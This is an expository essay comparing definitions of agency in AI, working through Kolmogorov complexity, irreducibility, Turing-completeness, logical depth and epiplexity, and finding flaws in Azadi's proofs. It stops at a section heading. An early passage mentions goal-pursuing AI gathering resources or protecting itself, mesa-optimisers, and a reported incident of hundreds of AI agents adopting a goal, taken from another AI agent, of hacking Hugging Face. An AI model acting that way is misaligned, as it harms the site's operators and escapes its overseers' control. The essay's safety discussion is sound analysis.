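# Competing definitions of agency in AI: compression, incomputability and optimisation

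## What is the dispute about, and which concepts does it use?

An agent is ordinarily something that acts, such as a person, an animal, a firm or perhaps a robot. Researchers in AI, biology and philosophy have tried to define the term exactly enough to apply it to machines, but the same machine can be an agent under one definition and not under another. For example, one device might flip a coin every minute and move a step left on heads and a step right on tails. Nobody can predict where it will be in an hour, and it has no destination. A thermostat set to 20 °C is predictable to anyone who knows the room's temperature, and it keeps the room near 20 °C through cold nights and open windows. The coin-flipping device therefore meets a requirement that agents be unpredictable and the thermostat does not, but the thermostat has the better claim if agents must steer towards a goal.

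One family of definitions ties agency to unpredictability. Azadi (2025) gives its fullest recent statement in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, arguing that there must be some questions about a truly autonomous system's future that no general method of prediction can answer. He calls this unpredictability "constitutive" of autonomy, rather than just a gap in the observer's knowledge. The intuition behind these definitions is that if a short formula yields everything a system will ever do, the system looks like a mechanism and its free choice looks like an illusion. Two stricter requirements come from this intuition. The system's behaviour must have no description much shorter than itself, and the system must be able to carry out any computation. Azadi offers a proof of the second requirement.

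The other family of definitions ties agency to goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency as observable behaviour that consistently steers outcomes towards particular targets despite obstacles. Its example is a chess program that reaches checkmate however strong the opponent, and the definition does not depend on whether the program "wants" anything. Cybernetics, economics and much of AI research use definitions of this kind. Some of them reverse the first family's requirement by defining an agent as a system whose behaviour becomes shorter to describe once the observer knows its goal. For example, someone who knows that a thermostat is set to 20 °C can predict the room's temperature this evening without looking at the wiring.

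Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, compares the two families and finds an apparent paradox: a perfect optimiser would be predictable, and therefore unfree by the first family's standard.

Defining agency matters in practice because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals of their own, which presupposes some way to tell which systems those are. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper largely from the AI company DeepMind, gives the usual reasons for concern. A system that competently pursues a goal may do harm in circumstances its designers never anticipated, and it may gather resources or protect itself because doing so helps with almost any goal. Kapelko is particularly concerned about mesa-optimisers, which are systems that training has turned into optimisers in their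 own right, possibly for something other than what the trainers intended. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Levine, the goal came from another AI agent rather than a human.

A definition should settle whether "goal" is the right word for what went on inside those systems. Researchers disagree about whether to infer goals from behaviour or search for them in a system's internal states, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither approach allows objective measurement.

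### Six systems to try the definitions on

Definitions of agency are easiest to judge by applying them to specific cases. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists test examples that include humans, natural selection, a plant, a thermostat and a bottle cap. Six systems are enough to show most of the differences between the two families of definitions.

- A stone dropped from a tower. Leaving air resistance aside, it has fallen ½gt² metres after t seconds, where g is about 9.8, which makes 44 metres after three seconds.
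- A thermostat set to 20 °C, which switches a heater on below that temperature and off above it.
- The coin-flipping device, which moves left or right at random whatever happens around it.
- Rule 110, a cellular automaton, which is to say a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and all change together, step after step, by one fixed rule. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states the rule in a sentence: a 0 becomes a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1s. Starting from a single 1 among zeros, the next rows read 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, and the pattern soon grows very intricate.
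- A chess program that looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well.
- A language model run in a loop with tools and memory. The model itself takes in text and gives out a probability for each possible next word or word-fragment; repeated draws from those probabilities produce more text. An ordinary program around the model reads the result, carries out any request in it to search the web or run code, adds the outcome to the record and calls the model again. A file of notes carries information over from one session to the next.

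The last system is what people now usually mean by an "AI agent". Levine notes that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, whereas their successors browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long projects. He places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on a rising scale of agency and asks what exactly increases along it. Any exact answer needs terms that come mostly from the theory of information and computation.

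### Policies, entropy and the length of descriptions

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Levine writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a after the history h, where the history contains every previous observation and action. The thermostat's policy uses only the latest reading. The coin-flipping device's policy gives each move a probability of one half regardless of the history. That policy fits on one line, but a record of the device's moves could run to any number of pages. Anyone who claims that an agent's "behaviour" is long or short to describe therefore has to specify whether they mean the policy or the record.

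Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it happens. It is the average number of bits needed to say which outcome occurred, given the probabilities of each. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, since an observer who always guesses heads will usually be right. The position of the stone after three seconds has an entropy of zero, because only one outcome is possible.

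Often, though, an observer has a single record and doesn't know the probabilities behind it. Kolmogorov complexity applies to the record alone. For a string x, it is written K(x) and is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A program that prints a million zeros needs only a short loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down. But the shortest program that prints the results of a million fair coin flips, written as zeros and ones, almost certainly has to contain the whole list.

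The reason is that there are few short programs. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that, as a result, fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length has a program more than k bits shorter than the string. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a million fair coin flips is therefore less than one in a million. A string is incompressible if its shortest program is about as long as the string itself. The two measures also approximately agree for long sequences. A million flips of the nine-in-ten coin have a Kolmogorov complexity of about 470,000 bits, which is the entropy per flip times the number of flips.

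A variant, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. For example, the thermostat's record of switching on and off over a winter may look quite irregular because the weather is irregular. A program of a few lines can reproduce the whole record when given the temperature readings as y, so most of the record's complexity came from outside the thermostat.

K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose we have the shortest Java program for a string and want the string's complexity in LISP. A translator for Java programs can be written in LISP. Putting it in front of the Java program gives a LISP program for the same string, longer by the length of the translator. The same argument works in the other direction, so for any two general-purpose languages |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C, where C does not depend on x. C is negligible for a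 sufficiently long record, but for a record of ten actions it can be larger than the complexity being measured. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore regard statements about the exact complexity of one particular string as not very meaningful. A claim that a system's behaviour is incompressible is about how the complexity of its record grows as the record gets longer.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Ordinary compression software gives an upper limit on K(x), and a longer search may lower that limit, but in general nobody can tell whether it has reached K(x). For example, the digits of π look random and a standard compressor finds no pattern in them, yet a short program can print as many of them as one likes. An observer can prove that a record is compressible by producing a short program for it, but no general method can prove that a record is incompressible.

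### Questions without a general answer

Some questions about programs have no general method of solution, however much time is available. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that one could. A programmer could then write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the first program to find out whether the given one would stop when run on its own text. The second program runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When run on its own text, the second program therefore stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

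A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly, as is the case here. The term applies to the class, not to any one question in it. The answer to a question about one particular program is either yes or no, so a program that just prints the right word answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which word that is.

Turing did his proof for an idealised computer, now known as a Turing machine, which has a head that moves along an unlimited tape and reads and writes symbols according to a finite table of instructions. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it. A system is Turing-complete if, given unlimited memory, it can likewise carry out any computation that any computer can. It is much more surprising that Rule 110 is Turing-complete than that general-purpose programming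 languages are, since people designed those languages to be.

Cook gives a recipe that converts any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row for Rule 110, such that the sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the machine halts. A general method for telling from the starting row whether that sequence will ever appear would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. This is true even though each step of Rule 110 is fully determined by the one before. *Physical unknowables* states the general result: for any deterministic system that supports universal computation, the general problem of forecasting has no solution.

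### Processes without a shortcut

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states much faster than by running it step by step. The concept comes from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. For such a process, according to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), "there is no formula that directly gives step n". *More complex complexity*, by Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues, illustrates the concept by comparing sunlight with forests. An astronomer can calculate how sunlight will fall on the Earth in a distant century without following the planet through every day in between, but a forester has no such shortcut for predicting where each tree will stand.

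Cellular automata make the idea precise enough to test. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) examines the 256 simplest ones, including Rule 110. Starting from a single 1, computing row n step by step takes up to about n² cell updates, or about a million for row 1,000. Under Rule 158, every row repeats a simple pattern, so anyone can write out the 2,001 cells of row 1,000 directly. No such pattern is apparent for Rule 110, but Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether one exists that nobody has noticed. Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal doesn't settle this, because it relies on elaborate starting rows rather than a single 1.

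Wolfram's definition also needs repair because, taken literally, it requires every way of computing row n to pass through every earlier row exactly. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that a program could compute slightly altered rows and convert only the last one back. Such a program would count against irreducibility because it avoids the automaton's own states, even though it saves no work. Under their own definition, a process is irreducible if every program that computes its states must follow approximately the same path, producing along the way data from which each earlier state can be recovered with little computation. They prove that no program can compute the states of such a process faster than the process itself does.

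Some kinds of forecast may still be possible for an irreducible system. Nobody can follow each molecule in a tank of gas, but a simple law relates the gas's temperature and pressure. Beckage and colleagues conclude that, in general, prediction often remains possible with less detail.

### Random, undecidable and slow

People call a system unpredictable when its behaviour is random, when questions about it are undecidable, or when it is slow to predict. These are different properties, and inferring one from another requires justification.

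A million fair coin flips are random, but they involve no lengthy computation, and any question about the finite list of results is easy to decide once the list is available. Before the flips, the observer lacks information that a faster computer would not supply. *Physical unknowables* calls the unpredictability of such chance systems trivial because it follows directly from the assumption of chance.

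*Comments on indeterminism and undecidability* (2021) notes that a sequence may have undecidable bits and still not be random. One example comes from numbering all Turing machines, starting each on a blank tape, and writing a 1 for every machine that eventually halts and a 0 for every machine that does not. No program can keep printing this sequence correctly forever, because it would solve a version of the halting problem. But the first million bits can be computed from the number of the first million machines that halt, which takes only about 20 bits to write. A program can run those machines side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. This string is therefore nearly as compressible as a million zeros. Unpacking it would take an extremely long time, and Zwirn and Delahaye mention it as a likely case of large "logical depth", the time that the shortest program for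 a string needs to produce it. A string of coin flips has hardly any depth, because its shortest program just copies it out.

A system can be slow to predict even when the question about it is decidable. If the chess program searches to a fixed depth and uses no randomness, an observer can find its move in a given position by running a copy. The copy may take as long as the original, but it always produces an answer. For Rule 110, decidability depends on the question. An observer can find row one million from a given finite pattern on a background of zeros by computing each row in turn. The same method may not settle whether a certain pattern will ever appear, because an observer who has computed a billion rows without seeing it still cannot tell whether it will appear later.

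## Must an agent's behaviour be incompressible?

Azadi states in his Proposition 2 that the Kolmogorov complexity of an autonomous system's trajectory, the record of what it does over time, grows linearly with time. Kapelko adopts this as a strict form of the unpredictability requirement, under which an agent must constantly generate new information, so that nobody could have predicted its history in advance.

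In symbols, if x₁…x_t is the record of the first t steps, there must be some rate r > 0 such that K(x₁…x_t) ≥ rt for every sufficiently large t. If r is one tenth of a bit per step, for example, no program shorter than 100 million bits could print the agent's first billion steps.

### The intuition that agents have no short formula

Kapelko starts by observing that people don't regard something as an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour, as ½gt² describes the motion of a falling stone. The forum post *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* gives more everyday examples. Someone using a faulty program often feels that a hostile mind is working against them, whereas the programmer just sees bugs. The better video game players can predict computer-controlled characters, the less those characters seem like agents. One commenter had the same experience with his friends. After enough practice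 at a fighting game, he could beat them by waiting for reactions that never varied, and it felt like playing against the computer. The best player in his state then told him that he played like a robot too.

These examples are evidence about when people see agency in something, which may differ from when agency is present. Another commenter had written a simulated robot that hunts for food particles. He knew exactly how it worked and still credited it with a limited kind of agency. A third pointed out that a player with predictable moves may seem stupid but is still making choices.

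Coin flips and dice are a further difficulty, because they are unpredictable but hardly anyone takes them for agents. The post tries to deal with this by separating randomness from uncertainty. It argues that calling something random is already a useful prediction, and that things seem like agents when an observer can't make any useful prediction at all. But Kolmogorov complexity doesn't capture this distinction, since random strings have the highest complexity, so the formal condition leaves out the qualification that made the intuition plausible.

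### How fast the history of a deterministic system can grow

No published reply to Azadi appears to test the growth rate. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, discusses Azadi's work but disagrees about the direction of the argument. Clech begins with an independent account of agency and declines to infer agency from computational difficulty. However, the growth rate is easy to check using only the standard properties of Kolmogorov complexity.

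Suppose that a deterministic agent interacts with a deterministic environment and that nothing else affects either of them. Let p be the agent's program and e the environment's. Anyone who has both can reproduce the whole history by running them together, and needs only the number t to know when to stop. Therefore

K(x₁…x_t) ≤ K(p, e) + K(t) + c,

where K(p, e) is the length of the shortest program that prints both p and e, and the constant c covers the instructions for running them together. K(t) is at most about log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t, plus a constant. Writing t in binary takes about log₂ t bits, and marking where the number ends takes the rest. The complexity of the history therefore grows at most logarithmically.

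For example, suppose that the agent and its environment together take 10,000 bits to describe and that each step adds one bit to the record. After a billion steps, the record is a billion bits long. The number one billion takes 30 bits to write and about 10 more to mark where it ends, so the complexity of the record is at most about 10,040 bits plus a constant. Running the system a thousand times longer raises this limit by only about 11 bits. If the condition required one tenth of a bit per step, the complexity would have to increase from 100 million bits to 100 billion.

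By contrast, the record of the coin-flipping device's first billion moves almost certainly has a complexity of about a billion bits, practically the maximum for a record of that length. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* states the general principle that a short program can output a patternless string only by generating it at random. Linear growth in complexity therefore requires a steady supply of random input, and the coin-flipping device gets the highest score even though it pursues no goal.

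No system with a finite description meets the condition in a deterministic world. A defender could reply that the real world contains random events, on which the inequality sets no limit, but then the condition excludes almost nothing. A thermostat switches on and off in response to the weather, so if the weather keeps supplying fresh randomness, the complexity of the thermostat's record grows linearly and the thermostat meets the condition. So does a speck of dust in a glass of water, which the surrounding molecules knock about at random.

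### Actions given observations

Kapelko argues that an observer who knows the formula of an agent's optimiser still cannot predict what the agent will do without the entire database of its past experience. This is true of any system with a memory. A thermostat that responded to the average temperature over the past month would be unpredictable to anyone who lacked a month of readings. His account therefore suggests a more careful version of the incompressibility requirement, based on how much of the complexity in the record of an agent's behaviour remains once the observer has that database.

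The conditional complexity K(x|y) answers this. Let o₁…o_t be the agent's observations and a₁…a_t its actions, and suppose that its policy π is deterministic. A program that receives the observations as input can apply π to the first one to get the first action, then to the first two observations and the first action to get the second action, and so on until the observations run out. It needs to contain only π and a few fixed instructions, so

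K(a₁…a_t | o₁…o_t) ≤ K(π) + c.

This limit doesn't depend on t, since the list of observations determines how many actions to compute. It also holds for agents that learn. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so π already includes the rule by which the agent learns. Given the agent's observations, its actions over any length of time contain no more information than its policy does.

If the policy is random, the complexity of the actions can grow without limit, typically at a rate equal to the entropy of the choices. But this growth has little to do with agency. A chess program that flips a coin between two equally good moves about once every ten turns meets the condition, because the complexity of its record, given its opponents' moves, grows by about a tenth of a bit per turn. If its programmer made it take the alphabetically first of the two moves instead, it would play just as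 well but no longer meet the condition.

The limit places little constraint on records shorter than the policy. For example, a neural network with ten billion 16-bit weights may take up to 160 billion bits to describe, so the complexity of its actions could grow linearly for as long as anyone is likely to observe it. A defender could therefore require linear growth only over an agent's actual lifetime. But a device that only reads out a stored list of 160 billion coin flips, one per step, meets that requirement for its first 160 billion steps.

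### Azadi's inequality

The same reasoning undermines Azadi's Definition 3, which expresses computational irreducibility in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Let P be a program, i an input, P(i) the output and T(i) the number of steps that P takes to produce it. The process is irreducible under this definition if

K(P(i)|i) ≥ T(i) − c

for some constant c. The inequality requires the output to contain about one bit of information for every step of the computation.

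No computable process with an unbounded running time satisfies the inequality. An observer who has the input i can produce P(i) by running P, so K(P(i)|i) never exceeds the length of P plus a constant, while T(i) has no upper bound. For example, computing row 1,000 of Rule 110 step by step from a single 1 takes up to about a million cell updates, so the inequality would require the row to contain about a million bits of information. But the row is only 2,001 cells long, and a program of perhaps a few hundred bits can produce it from the number 1,000.

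The only computable processes that are irreducible under Definition 3 are programs that always stop within some fixed number of steps, which nobody would call hard to predict. If a program never takes more than 100 steps, for example, the inequality holds with c = 100, whatever the program does.

The definition conflates the length of a string's shortest description with whether the process that produces the string can be sped up, two properties that Wiles distinguishes in *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility*. A process can have a very short description and still be slow to compute, so Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility by the path and time of a computation, without reference to the length of its output's description. The argument against Azadi's inequality doesn't affect their definition, but their definition doesn't imply linear growth.

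Irreducibility also does not rule out the less detailed forecasts that Beckage and colleagues described. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical paper on emergence, likewise argues that something unpredictable by the highest standards may still be predictable by lower ones.

### Measures that count computing time

The refutation of linear growth depends on the fact that Kolmogorov complexity unrealistically ignores how long a program takes to run. A short program that needs a trillion years to print an agent's history would not help anyone predict the agent's behaviour. Several other measures account for running time or separate patterns from noise. Azadi says his framework needs two of them, logical depth and effective complexity, as refinements.

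Two strings of about a million bits are enough to compare the measures. One is the record of a million moves by the coin-flipping device. The other is the final row after running Rule 110 for 250,000 steps on a ring of a million cells. The starting row is the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, written one after another until the ring is full. A program of a few hundred bits can print this final row, but simulating every step takes 250 billion cell updates.

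The simplest change is to set a time limit. The time-bounded complexity of a string x, written K^T(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within T steps. For the million coin flips it is still about a million bits, because a time limit can only rule programs out. For Rule 110 the value depends on the limit. If T is a trillion steps, the simulation has time to finish, and the row's complexity stays at a few hundred bits. If T is ten million steps, the simulation cannot finish, so the complexity may be far higher unless some other short program prints the row in time. The coin-flipping device still has the highest score in either case.

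Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds a penalty for running time instead of setting a limit. Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that print x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is its running time. Unlike K(x), Kt(x) can be computed in principle, because only finitely many combinations of program and running time could do better than copying out the string. Because of the logarithm, however, even a long running time adds little to Kt. The 250 billion updates for the row of Rule 110 add only 38 bits to the few hundred that the program takes. The coin flips have a Kt of about a million bits, plus 20 for the time it takes to copy them, so Kt ranks the two strings in the same order as K.

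These measures also separate systems that no practical observer could tell apart. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Much of cryptography rests on the conjecture that such generators exist. Suppose somebody secretly replaced the coin in the coin-flipping device with a generator and a 256-bit seed. The device would look as unpredictable as before. But as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, its time-bounded complexity would fall from a million bits to the combined length of the seed and the generator. Its Kt would fall in the same way.

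### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures only running time. One common version takes the running time of the fastest program that outputs a given string and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, where s is a small allowance. Without the allowance, the depth would depend too much on accidents of programming, since adding a few bits to a program can make it run much faster.

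The coin-flipping device scores low on this measure, because copying out its million moves takes only about a million steps. The row of Rule 110 has a depth of at most about 250 billion steps, but the true figure could be much lower if a program of similar length can compute the row faster. *Explaining Emergence*, which uses a definition of irreducibility like Zwirn and Delahaye's, notes that nobody has yet rigorously proved that Rule 110 meets that definition.

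The result also depends on what counts as the behaviour. If the record includes all 250,000 rows, it has about 250 billion cells, and simulating the automaton takes about one update per cell. Printing that many zeros would take about as long. The full record is therefore no deeper than its length requires, although its last row may be very deep for its length.

Depth fits the intuition about agents better than complexity does. A long record of good chess moves may take a lot of searching to reproduce, and a program that wastes time doesn't make its output deeper, because depth depends on the fastest of the nearly shortest programs. A single game is too short to show this, though. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move takes about 5 bits to record and a game of 40 moves takes 200. If the chess program is 10,000 bits long, a list of the moves is shorter than the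 program until the record covers about 50 games.

But a deep record shows only that a long computation took place somewhere. A machine that plays back the moves of old chess games produces a record exactly as deep as the original. The string showing which of the first million Turing machines halt is probably deeper still, and has nothing to do with pursuing a goal. The thermostat's record is shallow given the temperature readings, because its rule takes almost no time to run. Depth can therefore rank an automaton with no goal above a device that has one.

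### Effective complexity

Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed, is the length of a highly compressed description of something's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Suppose a device flips a coin a thousand times and prints each result ten times in a row. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is about a thousand bits, nearly all of which specify how the coin landed. The only regularity is that each result appears ten times in a row, which takes very few bits to describe.

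A related measure called sophistication makes this precise. Finzi and colleagues define the sophistication of a string x as the smallest K(S) among the sets S that contain x as a typical member. x is typical if K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c, where |S| is the number of strings in the set and c is a small allowance. This means that specifying x, given the set, must take almost as many bits as specifying a randomly chosen member.

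For a million coin flips, S can be the set of all strings of a million bits. Describing this set takes only the number one million and a few instructions, so the coin-flipping device scores close to zero. The row of Rule 110 also scores low, because it is a typical member of the set that contains only itself, so its sophistication is at most about its Kolmogorov complexity of a few hundred bits. If agents must have high effective complexity, neither system qualifies, but a system with a long and intricate policy might.

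After this change, however, no system with a finite program can meet any version of the linear-growth condition, because its effective complexity grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps. For a deterministic system, the description of the regularities need not be much longer than the programs of the agent and its environment together with the number of steps. Random input doesn't alter this limit, because it adds to the part of the record that effective complexity leaves out.

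Finzi and colleagues draw on Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for any formal system of mathematics there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. The same limit applies to sophistication, up to a constant, and on typical Turing machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. Someone who believed that agents have a sophistication of at least a million bits could therefore never prove that a particular system meets that threshold.

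### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues think that measures of this kind fail because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both short, so by Kolmogorov complexity AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Yet it ended up with megabytes of learned weights and played better than any human. For an observer with limited computing power, having the algorithm is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

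Their alternative, epiplexity, measures how much structure such an observer can find in data. Imagine sending the data to somebody in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns a probability to each possible version of the data and does so within a time limit T. The second part uses those probabilities to specify which version actually occurred, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits for data X. Let P* be the program that makes the expected total, |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], as small as possible. Then

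S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)],

where S_T is the epiplexity and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. Both are properties of a source of data with given probabilities, rather than of a single string.

The coin-flipping device has a time-bounded entropy of one bit per move and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. The result is nearly the same if a pseudorandom generator replaces the coin. Finzi and colleagues prove that the generator's output has nearly maximal entropy and nearly constant epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time (a standard definition of efficient computation). These measures therefore avoid the anomaly that affected time-bounded complexity and Kt.

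In practice, the researchers estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data. They measure its prediction error in bits during training and add up the amounts by which the error exceeds its final level. With coin flips the error never falls, and with a simple repeating pattern it falls almost at once, so the total is small in both cases. The total is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

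In one experiment, the researchers used cellular automata from the same family as Rule 110. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given a random starting row. The models quickly learned Rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, so its data had little entropy or epiplexity. They made no progress on Rule 30, whose data had maximal entropy and no epiplexity. On Rule 54 they improved slowly as training continued, and its data had by far the most epiplexity of the three. Rule 110 belongs to the same class as Rule 54 in Wolfram's classification, so its data would probably have high epiplexity too, but this is an inference.

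A high score of this kind may disappear when the observer has more computing power. In a further experiment on Rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could work through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct model did better. It had to learn how patterns move and collide, and epiplexity rose as it learned more. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step model did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule itself, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly even though the automaton was the same.

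Information about the source can have the same effect. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse once the observer has the simulator's code. Similarly, a user may see a hostile mind in a faulty program where the programmer sees a bug. An AI system's developers and its users could therefore assign very different scores to the same behaviour.

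Epiplexity does not support a linear-growth condition either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if certain cryptographic functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. For real data, they estimate growth from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of models of different sizes. By these estimates, the structure that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract from D words or word fragments grows as D^(1−β), where β is a positive constant that depends on the type of data. If β were 0.3, ten times as much text would contain only about five times as much structure.

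Epiplexity has a further weakness as a test of agency, which logical depth shares. It describes data and not the system that produced them, so a machine that plays back recorded chess games scores as highly as the people who played them. The score also depends on the format of the game records. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same large collection of online chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. With enough computing power, the models extracted more structure from the second format, because they had to infer how the game could have reached that position.

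## Must an agent be Turing-complete?

Azadi's main argument for tying agency to unpredictability starts from a definition of autonomy that does not mention computation. He argues that any autonomous system that aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete. From this he infers that some question about the system's future is undecidable, and then that its behaviour is computationally irreducible. If the argument worked, unpredictability would follow from autonomy and would not have to be added to the definition of an agent.

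### A thermostat with one bit of memory

Under Azadi's Definition 4, a system is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- Internal state independence: the system has internal states that depend on more than its current observations, so its history can affect what it does.
- Generative decision-making: part of the rule that updates the system comes from its own internal logic, so outside stimuli do not fully determine its actions.
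- Effective environmental coupling: the system can read from its environment and write to it.

A thermostat with one bit of memory meets all three. Suppose it switches the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, and leaves the heater alone in between. At 20 °C, the heater is on if the room was more recently below 19 °C than above 21 °C, and off otherwise, so the current temperature doesn't determine what the thermostat does. The thermostat also reads the temperature and changes it by heating the room. Azadi adds that generative decision-making makes an agent "a source of novel behaviors", which might exclude thermostats, but he doesn't define novelty.

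### The proof that autonomous systems are universal

According to Theorem 1, a system that meets Definition 4 and aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete. Azadi starts his proof with a universal Turing machine. He matches each of the machine's states to a different internal state of the agent, makes the agent's decision rule copy the machine's table of instructions, and uses the environment as the tape. The agent's goal is to reach the state in which the machine accepts its input. An agent built this way can carry out any computation.

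However, this shows only that some systems that meet Definition 4 are Turing-complete, whereas the theorem is about all of them. A given agent already has a decision rule, and Azadi can't replace it with a more convenient one. Some agents also have too few internal states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a very small universal Turing machine that still has 15 states, while the thermostat has two.

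The construction also needs an unusual environment that works like a Turing machine's tape, which has no end and keeps each symbol in place until the machine comes back to it. A room's temperature can't do this because it is a single number that drifts. Even if the environment does work as a tape, the agent is only the finite part of the machine, with a fixed number of states and a fixed table of rules, so the universality belongs to the agent and its environment together. Similarly, someone who can add single digits can add numbers of any length on paper, but will soon lose track without it.

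Azadi also argues by contradiction. In Lemma 1, he states that if a system is less powerful than a Turing machine, an outside algorithm can decide every property of its behaviour. He then argues that an autonomous agent can simulate a universal machine, so some of its properties are undecidable and it cannot be less powerful than a Turing machine. But he relies on the construction above for the claim that an agent can simulate a universal machine, so this argument has the same gap.

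Lemma 1 is false in any case. Azadi considers three kinds of weaker machine: finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and no other memory; pushdown automata, which add a stack; and linear bounded automata, which are Turing machines that can use only the tape holding their input. For finite and pushdown automata, he points out that an algorithm can tell whether the machine accepts any input at all. For linear bounded automata, he mentions only that an algorithm can tell whether the machine stops on a given input.

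No algorithm can decide, for every linear bounded automaton, whether it accepts at least one input. For any Turing machine and input, one can build a linear bounded automaton that checks whether a string is a complete, step-by-step record of the machine halting on that input. The automaton needs no space beyond the record because it only has to compare each step with the next. It accepts some string if and only if the Turing machine halts on that input, so an algorithm that could decide whether such automata accept anything would also solve the halting problem.

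A safety tester might want to know whether any sequence of inputs would make an agent do something harmful. No general method can answer that question, even for some classes of system well short of Turing completeness.

### Undecidable questions and fast predictions

Azadi defines the External Prediction Problem as deciding whether a given agent and environment, starting from a given state, will ever reach a state with a given property. In Theorem 2, he states that for every agent that meets Definition 4, this problem is undecidable for at least one property. His proof again uses the simulated universal machine. An observer who could always tell whether the agent will reach the machine's halting state could solve the halting problem.

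The thermostat is a counterexample. Suppose the room's temperature can take 400 values, from 0.0 to 39.9 °C, and that the current temperature and whether the heater is on determine the next temperature. The thermostat and the room then have 800 joint states, so they must return to an earlier state within 800 steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. An observer can therefore find out whether they will ever reach a certain state by simulating 800 steps.

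The theorem holds for an agent that controls a universal machine with an unlimited tape. Even then, as with the halting problem, the undecidability applies to the class of all starting states, one for each program that could be written on the tape, and not to the single state in which an actual agent starts. Individual cases can be unprovable, but only relative to a set of axioms. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, some Turing machines never halt although the axioms don't prove it. Another set of axioms can settle any particular case, so the limit comes from the choice of axioms and isn't a property of the run.

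Azadi's Theorem 3 states that if a property of an agent's long-term behaviour is undecidable, then the agent's evolution from some starting states is computationally irreducible. The proof begins with the set of starting states for which the property is undecidable, and wrongly asserts that this set isn't empty. It is empty because a question about a single starting state is always decidable.

The rest of the proof doesn't work either. Azadi supposes that a fast predictor exists and uses it to check for the property at each time step in turn. This procedure finds the property if it ever occurs and searches forever if it doesn't. Ordinary simulation does the same thing more slowly, so the predictor doesn't contradict undecidability.

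A slowed-down computer shows that Theorem 3 itself is false. The computer is a universal Turing machine with an added clock, which makes it carry out one step at each of the times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and wait in between. By time one billion it has carried out only 30 steps, since 2²⁹ is the largest power of two below a billion. An observer can find its state at that time by working through 30 steps instead of a billion, whatever program is on the tape. Yet the slowed machine halts if and only if the original does, so whether it ever halts is still undecidable.

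### Universal systems without goals, and agents without universality

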